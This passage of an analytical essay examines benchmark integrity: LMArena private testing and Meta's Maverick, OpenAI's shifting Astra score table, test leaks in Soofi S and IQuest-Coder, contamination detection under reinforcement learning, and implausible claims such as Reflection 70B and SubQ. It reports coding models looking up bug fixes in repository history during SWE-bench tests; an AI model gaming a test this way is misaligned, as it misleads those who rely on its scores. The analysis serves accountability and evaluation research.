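It is harder to say how much Meta could have gained. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the result came from the researchers' arbitrary choice of how much the versions differed. Arena estimated that a company testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would vanish as new votes came in.

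The objection to the simulation is fair, but Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment. They entered the same model on LMArena twice under different names, without telling the site. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that can see both scores can benefit from that noise by publishing the higher one.

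The experiment allows a rough estimate without the simulation. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these were the usual 95% margins. The best of 27 equally good entries would then score about 22 points too high on average, which is twice Arena's figure and less than a quarter of the 100 points in the paper. A gain that size could move a model up several places, but it could hardly explain a fall from near the top to 32nd, so most of Maverick's advantage probably came from customizing it to please voters.

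Private testing may have helped with that customization too. Companies receive the questions that visitors ask their models, so testing more versions gives them more questions. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix containing 70% LMArena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, compared with 23.5% without that data. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

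The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could use it, and that it helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025. But in its rebuttal, Arena also promised to "explicitly state" that companies may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy did not say so explicitly.

In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The reply disappointed Willison because a company could still test dozens of models and choose which one to release. It is also hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 case, where the public score belonged to a model Meta had not released.

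LMArena has since tightened its rules. Under its policy of 27 May 2025 (LMArena, 2025), the public leaderboard lists only models that people can download or use. If a company tested more than 10 models in parallel, the winner's score is "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 votes after release. LMArena also promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that others could reproduce it. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard.

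They still allow a good deal of selection. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every private score and to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena did neither. A company that tests exactly 10 versions avoids the provisional mark and, by the arithmetic above, still gets about three-quarters of the gain it would get from testing 27.

### The Astra table, version by version

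OpenAI's launch of Astra in September 2026 raised a different problem, because the published scores changed within hours. OpenAI put the page online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, then took it down. It gave Fortune three successive explanations: a software bug, an internet outage, and a reason it could not disclose but said had nothing to do with the scores. By about 5 p.m. the page was back with different numbers. Forlini compared the archived copies and found changes in five tests. The last column below comes from a later copy of OpenAI's page.

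| Test and model | First version (%) | Revised version (%) | Later version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 87.8 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
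| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score changed one extra time. It was 83% when Forlini wrote on 4 September and later returned to 87.8%. Astra's score on that test stayed at 97.6% throughout, so the revision roughly doubled Astra's lead over Fable 5.1, from 10 points to 20, before OpenAI undid it.

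The revision made Astra look better on three of the five tests. On the other two, it helped Anthropic's models or narrowed Astra's lead over Sol. This is more mixed than The Next Web's conclusion that the changes ran mostly one way, and a split at least that favourable to Astra would happen half the time by chance. Most of the changes didn't last. Those that did gave Astra 0.2 points on a coding test and gave two Anthropic models 1.5 and 1.9 points on a medical one. If someone at OpenAI was trying to rig the table, they did it badly. But the flattering hallucination and mathematics figures were on the page when most readers first saw it, and many of them will not have looked again.

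OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations "have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Noise could easily explain the small change in the coding score, but it is a weaker explanation for the mathematics score. The published FrontierMath figures are consistent with a test of about 41 problems, in which case Fable 5.1's score fell by four problems and then rose by four. A new run could produce a change of that size. However, Forlini reports that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, and a copied score has no run-to-run noise. OpenAI states in its footnotes that it ran HealthBench Professional on the Claude models itself, but it does not state who ran FrontierMath on Fable 5.1.

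The hallucination test measures how often a model makes misleading claims about its own abilities. Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8, and both later returned to their starting values. When two models move together, the most likely cause is a change in the test or its grading, which would affect both, rather than a lucky run of Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained to Fortune that the system card doesn't give the number of questions. That number matters because chance could explain Astra's fall from 4.2% to 2% on a test of 200 questions, but not on one of 5,000.

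Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI openly does a mild form of this by publishing the best score at any reasoning effort. For ARC-AGI-3, Forlini found a score of 99.99% on OpenAI's live page, while ARC Prize had measured 99.9% with the powerful harness and 62.7% with the standard one. The six effort levels that ARC Prize tested with the powerful harness averaged 98.3%, so picking the best added 1.6 points, while the choice of harness added 37. Re-running tests may therefore be a smaller problem than the choice of harness.

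### A disclosure test

These cases suggest three questions about any selected score. Did the publisher disclose the selection? Could a reader tell which model and set-up produced the score? Did the publisher know it was giving a false impression?

Outsiders can usually answer the questions about disclosure and labelling from the published page. If the answer to either is no, and the effect is large enough to matter, the company has misreported a result and should correct it, whatever it intended. Falsification also requires knowledge, or at least recklessness, and evidence of either is normally inside the company.

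| Result | Did the publisher disclose the selection? | Could a reader identify the model and set-up? | Is there evidence of knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick's 1417 on LMArena | In part: Meta called the version experimental but not the one chosen from many | Only a reader who noticed the label and understood it | Meta knew the versions differed, but its label counts against an intent to hide this |
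| Llama 4's other benchmark scores, if LeCun is right | No | No | LeCun's remark, without records or names |
| Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% | Yes, in a note below the table | For Astra, yes; for Sol, no | None public |
| Astra's temporary 2% hallucination rate | OpenAI did not explain the change, and it may not have involved selection | No, because the system card gives too little detail | None public |

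This evidence doesn't prove that any of the four is falsification. The case LeCun described comes closest. If members of Meta's team did use different models for different benchmarks and publish the scores under one name, they must have known that the table described a model that did not exist. A log of which checkpoint earned each score could settle whether they used different models.

The Maverick case shows why a label may not be enough. Meta did use the word "experimental", but a reader could take that to mean an early version of the model it released, and LMArena thought Meta should have been clearer. Similarly, the mismatched harnesses in Astra's table misled The Next Web, whose journalists cover AI professionally. A disclosure should therefore appear next to the number it qualifies and include whatever a reader needs to make the comparison.

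Readers can't properly allow for a company publishing its best score unless they know the number of tries. Some developers will answer that readers already allow for it because everyone does it, but the number of tries can differ between companies. If every company published the best of five, the scores would all be too high but the ranking would be roughly fair. When one company publishes the best of 27 and another has a single try, the ranking is unfair too, and only the companies know by how much.

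Cost is a better objection, particularly for small developers. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 on the run in which Astra scored 99.9%, so five repeats would have cost nearly $100,000. OpenAI could afford that, but a university group could not. A group that can't pay for repeats can still disclose that it ran the test only once. A company that has already made 20 runs can publish the average beside the best at no extra cost.

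The question about knowledge has a weakness, though, because a company that keeps no count of its runs can truthfully say it doesn't know how much selection went into a score. Accepting that as a defence would protect the developers with the worst records. Anyone who picks the highest of several scores knows that there were others, and it is elementary statistics that choosing the maximum tends to inflate the result. A team that publishes a record score by a narrow margin without finding out how many runs lie behind it is at least careless, and it is reckless if a colleague has warned it about the problem.

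## When is careless handling of test data negligence?

A developer can leak a test by letting its questions get into the training data or by leaving the answers where the model finds them during the test. Either mistake raises the score even if nobody intends to cheat. The developer is negligent if a competent team would have foreseen the leak and could have prevented it with reasonable effort.

### How GPQA got into Soofi S

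A consortium of German research institutes and companies built Soofi S, an open language model for German and English, with money from the federal economics ministry. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) covered its release on 13 July 2026. The consortium said Soofi S had the highest average scores in both languages among "fully open" models, whose developers publish their data and code as well as the model. The tests included GPQA Diamond.

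The leak came through QA-base, a small part of the training data. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, explain that QA-base was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Many benchmarks have a training split for practice and a test split for scoring. Training on reworded practice questions is common, and the consortium points to similar material in two earlier open models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.

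GPQA has no practice questions. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets, all of GPQA's questions are in a single split with the default label "train". The consortium's software selected material by that label, so it included the test questions as practice questions. Reworded versions went into QA-base in English and machine-translated German.

Soofi S trained on QA-base during annealing, a late stage that uses the highest-quality data. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during this stage. The team monitored the scores and saw no jump when training reached the leaked questions. The rise also looked normal next to the gains on other tests, such as 9.0 points on MMLU-STEM, a test of science and mathematics, and 18.3 points on the coding test HumanEval.

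People outside the consortium found the questions by reading the published dataset. The consortium confirmed the leak, checked the rest of QA-base and found the same mistake with three other benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. It had not published scores on those three, but it named them so that nobody would mistake a high score for ability. By 24 July it had issued a corrected report, in which it attributed the mistake to the misleading label but said that checking whether a split labelled "train" really was one "was our responsibility".

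### How much did the leak matter?

Nobody knows how much of the 11.1-point rise came from the leak, because the consortium did not train a second model without the leaked questions. A rough comparison is possible with Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. The Decoder reported at launch that Soofi S was 9.6 points ahead of Nemotron on GPQA Diamond. Its lead was only 1.1 points on MMLU-STEM, and it was 0.2 points behind on MMLU-Pro, another test of academic knowledge. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so two equally good models would differ by that much by chance at most about one time in twenty. The leak may well have added several points, but Soofi S also beats Nemotron by 15.4 points on a mathematics benchmark with no known leak.

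The leak probably had little effect on the headline average. If the English average gave equal weight to about 20 tests, even the full 11.1 points would have raised it by less than 0.6. Soofi S leads Olmo 3, the next-best fully open model in English, by 1.5 points, and its lead in German is 5.9. So the consortium's statement that the rankings did not change is believable. The leak did more damage to the GPQA score itself, which some readers probably took as a measure of scientific knowledge.

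The consortium removed GPQA from every table, left out a group of "held-out" tests that had included it, and recalculated the averages for all 16 models. Soofi S's English average rose from 70.1 to 77.3 and its German average from 79.1 to 85.3, presumably because the withdrawn tests were harder than the rest. The comparison between models stayed fair, but anyone who saw both versions could have thought that Soofi S had improved.

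The consortium also released a corrected QA-base and described the incident on the web pages for the dataset and the model. Its software now checks each benchmark against an allowlist of the splits that the benchmark's original publication intended for training. It then screens the final training data for runs of consecutive words (n-grams) that appear in the tests.

The allowlist would have stopped this leak. The overlap screen probably would not have, because the leaked questions were reworded or translated, and *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that rewording defeats such filters. To catch a leak like this one, the consortium would have to screen the original questions before rewording them. Neither remedy removes what the model has already learned, and the scores in the corrected report still come from a checkpoint trained on the leaked questions.

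In its defence, the consortium argues that outsiders found the problem only because the data was public. It also says that it has released about 152,000 individual results for checking, that the affected data is a tiny part of the whole, and that a test on withheld questions confirmed its results. The last point is the strongest, since a model can't have memorised questions it never saw. But Ellamind, which ran the test, belongs to the consortium and employs three people named in the report, including the first author.

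The argument that QA-base was small is weak. It made up about 0.05% of the data prepared for annealing, but that is still 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), many times more than GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would take up.

### A score too low to believe

The same report also describes an error that made scores too low. The consortium first ran Minerva-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a harness that cut the model off after 1,024 tokens or at the first blank line. Strong models write long solutions, so many of their solutions were cut off before the answer. Soofi S scored 9.8% and Nemotron 5.6%. The team found the fault, removed the blank-line rule, raised the limit to 4,096 tokens and tested every model again. Soofi S then scored 79.4% and Nemotron 64.0%.

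People looked for a bug when a model that gets 86% on school mathematics produced a score of 9.8%, because that score was obviously wrong. An 11-point rise on GPQA was what the team hoped to see at that stage, so the error that raised that score stayed in the published results until people outside the team found it.

These are only two errors, and they differ in size. Anyone would notice a 70-point loss sooner than an 11-point gain, whatever result they were hoping for. A fairer test of the team's habits would compare errors of equal size in both directions, but the report has no such pair. The consortium also deserves credit for fixing the harness for its competitors as well as itself.

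Even so, developers can guard against the bias with little effort. Before a test, the team can write down the range of scores it expects, then investigate any result above or below it. It could also read as many answers from its most pleasing results as from its most disappointing ones. A team that looks for bugs only when it dislikes a score can't cite those searches as evidence of care, because they do nothing to protect readers from inflated scores.

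### Answers left in the test environment

IQuest-Coder is an example of the other kind of leak. IQuestLab released this family of coding models on 1 January 2026 and reported that its 40-billion-parameter model scored 81.4% on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That score put it ahead of much larger competitors.

Each task gives the model a copy of a software project from before someone fixed a bug. Programmers normally track a project's history in Git, which records each change as a "commit". According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the copies in IQuestLab's test environment still contained later commits, including the fixes, and the model looked up some of the solutions there. A developer who posts as Xeophon discovered this after the score had attracted a lot of attention.

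IQuestLab reran the test in the benchmark's official environment and got 76.2%. A technical review titled *IQuest-Coder-V1* attributes the error to an outdated version of the test environment. The project's own page, IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, now has the evaluation code and a complete record of what the model did on each task, so that others can check the new score. The page lists 76.2% among the model's "leading results" but does not mention the earlier 81.4%, so a newcomer would not learn that the score had been corrected.

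The difference is 5.2 points, or 26 tasks, though some of it may be noise from re-running the evaluation. If copying accounted for 26 of the 407 apparent successes, someone who read 50 of them at random would have come across at least one copied solution about 97% of the time. A text search for Git commands would have been even quicker.

IQuestLab had reason to check whether its model was finding answers in version histories. Angulo and colleagues cite warnings about this from 2025, by the benchmark's maintainers and by the US standards agency NIST. After other users of the benchmark reported the behaviour, NIST searched for it in the records of several models from its own tests. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later commits, though never the actual solution to its task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simpler precaution, in which Epoch deletes all history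 after the original fault report and blocks network access.

The developer did take some precautions against contamination. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes screening the training data for overlap with benchmarks, using n-grams and MinHash, which finds near-duplicate documents by comparing short fingerprints of them. This screening can't help when the model finds the answer during the test. IQuestLab should have understood the danger of a version history better than most, because it had trained its models on how software projects change from commit to commit.

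### What counts as reasonable care

A check is worth making if its burden is smaller than the harm it is likely to prevent. The checks in these two cases required very little work compared with training a model. Training Soofi S took about 253,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips, while one person could have read the descriptions of about 25 benchmarks in a day or two. The table lists the main checks and the problems they can miss.

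| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of training splits | Test sets with a misleading label | Test questions copied from elsewhere on the web | The Soofi consortium, after the leak |
| Overlap screening | Exact and nearly exact copies in the training data | Reworded or translated questions | IQuest-Coder's developers; the Soofi consortium, after the leak |
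| Deleting later history and blocking the network | Answers within the model's reach during a test | Anything the model learned in training | Epoch AI |
| Searching records of the test | A model that looked up the answer | Answers the model remembered | NIST |
| A second test on withheld questions | Inflation from leaked questions | Faults that affect both tests | Ellamind, for Soofi S |

The leak was easy to foresee, which counts against the Soofi consortium. The consortium had deliberately put benchmark material into its training data and was also using GPQA as a test, so the most obvious risk was mixing up practice questions and test questions. The leak would have been much harder to foresee if nobody had added benchmark questions on purpose and a few had slipped in among trillions of tokens of web text.

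The consortium was probably negligent, because split labels misled it on four of roughly 25 benchmarks, which is far too often to rely on them unchecked. Its best argument is that the labels are usually right and many competent teams would have trusted them. The harm was also modest, and the consortium corrected the error well. The case against IQuestLab is stronger, because other people had already reported the same flaw and shown how to avoid it. The benchmark's old test environment contributed to the error, but IQuestLab chose to publish a surprising score, apparently without reading enough of the model's work to see where the score came from.

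Common practice is only a partial guide to reasonable care. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers examine 41 documents, some from AI developers and some evaluation papers. No document addressed all five of the study's types of contamination, which include answers acquired during the test. Only 13% reported the elicitation budget, which is how much effort testers spent getting the best performance out of the model. The readers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a developer could match its peers and still do too little.

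Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a stricter rule for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of checks for leaks and, where a cleaner subset of the questions exists, a second score on that subset. Most developers publish less than this today. The demand is reasonable for a company that uses a score to sell its model, since the company must do most of the work anyway to know whether the score is right.

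### When the developer knows

There is no public evidence that anyone in the Soofi consortium knew about GPQA's label before the release. If an engineer had warned the team about the label and the team had published anyway, the leak would have been reckless, not just negligent.

The warnings about Git histories do not prove that IQuestLab was reckless either, because there is no public evidence that anyone on its team had read them. Such evidence could be a message that mentioned a warning, or a software update that the team had considered and postponed.

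A developer also has less excuse after its first mistake. When the Soofi consortium published its correction, it was already training a larger model, Soofi L. If the consortium trains that model on the old QA-base and publishes its GPQA score without a warning, it can't plead ignorance a second time. Any other developer that has read the warning on the dataset's page and still uses the old version can't plead ignorance either.

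A developer that knows about contamination can still publish the score with a warning. In July 2026, the model Grok 4.5's score on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, carried a footnote acknowledging known contamination. A footnote like this makes it hard to accuse the publisher of hiding the problem, but someone may still have been careless in letting the contamination happen. The warning also may not be enough for readers, who need an estimate of how much the contamination inflated the score, or a score on questions that did not leak. If the developer can't supply either, it should keep the score out of any ranking, because a reader who knows only that a number is too high can't compare it with a competitor's.

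### Why testing the model may not reveal a leak

Outsiders caught both leaks by examining data, software or records that the developers had made available. With a closed model, they can usually examine only the model itself. Several detection methods exist for this case, and most rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. Unusually high probabilities on a benchmark's questions therefore suggest that the questions leaked.

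Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten methods for detecting contamination. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, along with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 8.82 points higher than that of a copy trained only on clean data. They then trained the contaminated model further, using only clean questions, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers.

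AUROC, the statistic used to measure detection, is the probability that a method rates a leaked question as more suspicious than one the model was not trained on, so 50% is no better than guessing. The best method, LiRA, which assumes some knowledge of the training data, fell from 89.13% to 80.14% after the reinforcement learning. Simpler methods had started at around 73%. In a longer run of 156 steps, several of these came close to 50%, and many real reasoning models are trained for far more steps.

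Most of the benefit from cheating remained after reinforcement learning. The contaminated model was still 7.14 points above the clean copy, though this somewhat overstates its advantage because the clean copy had not had the extra training. The advantage was 5.0 points over a clean copy that had.

When Wang and colleagues continued with ordinary training on clean examples instead, the signs of contamination remained, so the model had not simply forgotten the leaked questions. They trace the effect to clipping, a feature of many reinforcement learning methods that limits how far a single answer can change the model. In their analysis, clipping lets the model's confidence on unseen questions catch up with its confidence on leaked ones. They tested this by comparing a training method without clipping to a variant that adds clipping and a related adjustment, and only the variant made the leak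 harder to detect.

Detection was even worse when the leaked questions were added at the very end of training, to a model that could already reason well. Almost every method did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had not been trained on, so the leaked ones no longer stood out.

These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and better detectors may appear, but the results still limit what an outsider can prove. A clean result from a weak detector is little evidence that a model is clean. A suspicious result is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether a leak was deliberate or accidental. Reinforcement learning can remove the signs of a leak, but developers routinely use it for ordinary reasons, so their disappearance doesn't point to a cover-up. A team could leak a benchmark into its training data by mistake, then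 unknowingly erase most of the evidence through normal training.

Soofi S was a base model, meaning it had not yet been tuned to follow instructions or to reason. The consortium was already testing versions that had been. If it had released only those versions and kept its data private, outsiders might never have found the leak. To prove negligence in such a case, an investigator would need the training data and the record of how the team selected it.

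### Does this punish open developers?

One objection is that blame will fall mainly on developers who let others check their work. Suppose an open developer and a closed one are equally careless, but outsiders find 90% of the open developer's test data leaks and only 5% of the closed one's. If each leak found carries the same penalty, the open developer can expect 18 times as much punishment. It could avoid most of that by publishing less, which would leave everyone else worse informed.

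Closed developers are not obviously more careful. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that it had helped create and that companies commonly cited when launching new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated". If so, some of the scores closed developers had published on it were probably inflated too, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to find out which.

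Open developers should not be excused for careless handling of test data. The Soofi consortium is right that publishing its data allowed others to find the error, but publication didn't prevent it. For the first days after launch, readers had a contaminated GPQA score and no warning, and a public body choosing a model then could have relied on that score. Openness is a good reason for lighter treatment once a leak is found, but it doesn't replace a check that would have taken a day or two.

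The better answer is to ask more of closed developers. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form for each published score, on which a developer can enter "unknown" for contamination. They argue that this is often the only truthful entry an outsider can make for a closed model. But the developer can run the overlap screen and publish the result, or let an outside tester give the model new questions of similar difficulty. If it does neither, readers should treat its score as unchecked and should not rank it above an open developer's merely because nobody has found a leak.

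## What does a developer owe when its claim seems implausible?

Readers doubt some results before anyone has found a fault in them, because the results are far ahead of what other developers have achieved. A developer that announces such a result owes readers stronger evidence than one that announces a 2-point improvement. How much stronger the evidence must be depends on how unlikely the claim was before anyone saw the evidence, and on how often a false claim would pass the same test.

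### How much evidence a surprise needs

Suppose a start-up called Larch announces a model that matches the world's best at a hundredth of the cost, and that only one in a hundred claims like this is true. Larch arranges a test, choosing both the tester and the tasks. True claims pass a test like this 90% of the time, and false ones pass 20% of the time because the company can steer the test towards what its model does well. Of 1,000 such claims, 9 of the 10 true ones pass, but so do 198 of the 990 false ones. A pass raises the probability that Larch's claim is true from 1% to only about 4%.

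Now suppose a tester with no ties to Larch writes new tasks and checks which model is answering them. Only 1% of false claims pass this stricter test, while 90% of true ones still do. Of the same 1,000 claims, 9 true ones and about 10 false ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a claim is true from 1% to about 48%.

Passing the strict test is stronger evidence than passing Larch's own only because the strict test stops more false claims, since it is no more likely to pass true ones. Larch's own test might have been enough for a modest claim, since passing it would raise the probability that such a claim is true from 50% to 82%.

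People will disagree about the claim's starting probability, which affects how confident they should be after the strict test. A reader who starts at 5% should end at 83%, but one who starts at 0.1% should end at only 8%. Larch can't settle that disagreement, but it can submit to a test that false claims rarely pass.

Failing a test doesn't prove a claim false either. In this example, one true claim in ten fails the strict test, so a claim that had a 50% chance of being true before the test still has a 9% chance after failing it.

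### Reflection 70B as breakthrough, fraud and error

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a modified version of one of Meta's Llama models. He called it "the world's top open-source model". Davison, in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, quotes his claim that it "clobbers Llama 3.1 405B", a model nearly six times its size.

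There were some reasons to believe Shumer. He credited a technique in which the model drafts an answer, looks for mistakes and corrects them, and other researchers had already described it. His company said it had checked for overlap with the test questions, according to The Decoder (2024). People could also download the model and test it themselves, which a fraudster would be unlikely to allow. VentureBeat (2024) announced "a new king in town". It later explained that it lacked the resources to run its own tests and that most developers it covered had been forthright.

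Two days after the release, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that the model scored no better than the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and well below Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said the upload had damaged the model's files. He then gave Artificial Analysis private access to a version on a company server. That version performed impressively, though still below the original claims, and the testers couldn't verify which model it was.

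On 8 September, the X user Shin Megami Boson accused Shumer of "fraud in the AI research community". Other users suspected that the private version was Anthropic's Claude, because some of its replies identified it as Claude and others seemed to omit the name. Shumer had also not mentioned at the launch his investment in Glaive, the company that supplied the training data. He replied that he had disclosed the investment before, and later described it as small.

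This was a good reason to investigate, but it didn't establish fraud. A damaged upload would also produce low public scores, and a model trained on text written by Claude may call itself Claude. The investment gave Shumer a motive to promote Glaive, but it doesn't show that he knew the scores were wrong.

Shumer did not directly answer the accusation. On 10 September he apologised, writing that he "got ahead of" himself. Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, had given him the benchmark scores. In a statement that VentureBeat published in full, Chaudhary denied serving any other company's model and admitted that he had not been able to reproduce the scores.

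About a month after the launch, Chaudhary explained in a post-mortem that a bug in the evaluation code had mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some results. He released the model, the training data and the code so that others could check. VentureBeat lists both sets of scores.

| Benchmark | At launch (%) | In the post-mortem (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 90.94 | +1.0 |
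| GPQA (graduate science) | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91 | 89.02 | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2 | 95.22 | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13 | 87.63 | −2.5 |

The pattern fits Chaudhary's explanation fairly well. The two largest drops are on MATH and GSM8K, the tests he said the bug had affected. The drop on HumanEval is three problems out of 164, which could easily be noise. Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores, but Yuchen Jin of the cloud company Hyperbolic Labs, who had worked hard to host the model, objected that at least four had changed. They may have disagreed only about whether a 2-point change counts.

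But the bug can't explain the first failed replication, because that was on MMLU, where the post-mortem score is slightly higher than the original. The damaged upload or a switch of models could explain it. One Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that behaved like the one people had complained about. The files released in October show what the October model could do, but not which model answered questions in September.

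The public evidence therefore supports a finding of error but does not prove fraud. Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder. Chaudhary wrote that he and Shumer should not have launched without testing, and that neither had checked whether other people could download and run the model. This is close to an admission of negligence, but not an admission that either man knew the scores were wrong.

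### Subquadratic and the 12 million tokens

When the Miami start-up Subquadratic launched on 5 May 2026 with $29 million in funding, it made a different kind of surprising claim (SiliconANGLE, *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI*, 2026). It said its model, SubQ, could take in 12 million tokens at once, about 12 times as many as leading models, and would need about a thousandth of the usual computing for attention, the step in which a model works out how the parts of a text relate to each other.

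Most language models use dense attention, which compares every token with every other. Doubling the length of the text therefore quadruples the work, and going from 1 million tokens to 12 million multiplies it by 144. Sparse attention compares only selected pairs. If choosing and comparing the pairs both take work proportional to the length, the same increase multiplies the work by only 12. It is hard to choose the right pairs with little computation, and a fast method that leaves out important pairs will miss relevant information.

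One engineer wrote on X that Subquadratic's model, SubQ, was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer (the design behind today's language models) or "AI Theranos", a reference to the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud. Cuth (2026), in *Real company. Unverified claims*, gave more careful reasons for doubt. Subquadratic had published neither the model nor a technical report, and had run its comparisons only once because of the cost. On MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find several items in a long text, the research version scored 83.0 by the company's account. The version meant for customers scored 65.9 when an unnamed third party tested it, and it could take only 1 million tokens.

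The record of earlier attempts was also discouraging. Cuth lists five earlier designs or families of designs that either fell behind dense attention in the largest models or kept a quadratic step. A sixth precedent came from the company Magic, which promised a context window of 100 million tokens, with attention that needed roughly 1,000 times less compute than a leading model's, in a 2024 announcement reproduced by Willison. Cuth found no public sign 21 months later that anyone outside Magic was using it.

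Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a record, so after six failures it gives a seventh attempt a one-in-eight chance of success. With the pass rates from the Larch example, passing a company-arranged test would raise that chance to 39%, and passing the strict test would raise it to 93%. These figures are rough because the six attempts differ so much, but they suggest that a reader could reasonably have doubted Subquadratic's claim in May without thinking it absurd, and that a good test could have changed the reader's mind.

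### What Appen tested

Subquadratic commissioned tests from Appen, a firm that supplies training data and evaluates models. *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reports that Appen reviewed the company's attention code and timed it against FlashAttention-2, a standard program for dense attention. At 1 million tokens, Subquadratic's code took 0.381 seconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4, a 56-fold difference. Subquadratic's code took 7.95 times as long when the text was 8 times as long, almost exactly as the company had claimed.

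This is good evidence about speed, from testers who had seen the code, but it covers only attention. Subquadratic itself says the 56-fold gain applies to a single attention layer, and a model also runs other computations.

The evidence about quality is weaker because Appen had only an API for the benchmarks, which let it send questions and receive answers. It could not confirm directly that the model answering them used the code it had timed. That confirmation matters because Subquadratic claims that one model is both fast and good, and fast methods and good models already exist separately. Artificial Analysis had a similar problem with Reflection's private version.

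*Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) describes a second round of tests, which Appen published in June. Appen hid a single fact in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it, 50 times at each length. The model succeeded in all 50 trials at both 1 and 2 million tokens, and in 49 of 50 (98%) at both 6 and 12 million. With so few trials, the true success rate at 12 million could be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%.

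Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) lists all four scores under the name SubQ 1.1 Small and doesn't mention the "nano" variant that earned the scores at 6 and 12 million tokens. The difference may be minor, but readers can't judge that unless they know about it, and 12 million tokens was the most surprising part of the claim.

Finding one fact is also much easier than using many. In May, Appen tested a harder retrieval task on texts of about 131,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell from 96% to 83% to 68% as it increased the difficulty. Appen attributed the fall to the design of the test. The newer model seems much better. Subquadratic reports an average of 99.12% across the 13 tasks in that suite, which would be impossible with a 68% on any of them. But that average is for texts about a hundredth of the advertised length.

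The efficiency figure also looks rounded up. Subquadratic reported a 64.5-fold saving at 1 million tokens. The saving should grow in proportion to the length, so it would be about 770-fold at 12 million tokens. That would still be remarkable, but it is less than the "nearly 1,000x" given on the same page.

The technology site Noqta reported that Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected SubQ was a modified open model and not one built from scratch. Subquadratic confirmed in its June technical report that it had started from an existing open model and replaced the attention. Starting from an open model doesn't make the new attention method any less real. Depue later said, according to The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*, that the company may have built something useful but that public evidence "does not yet justify the stronger claim".

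### Where verification stands now

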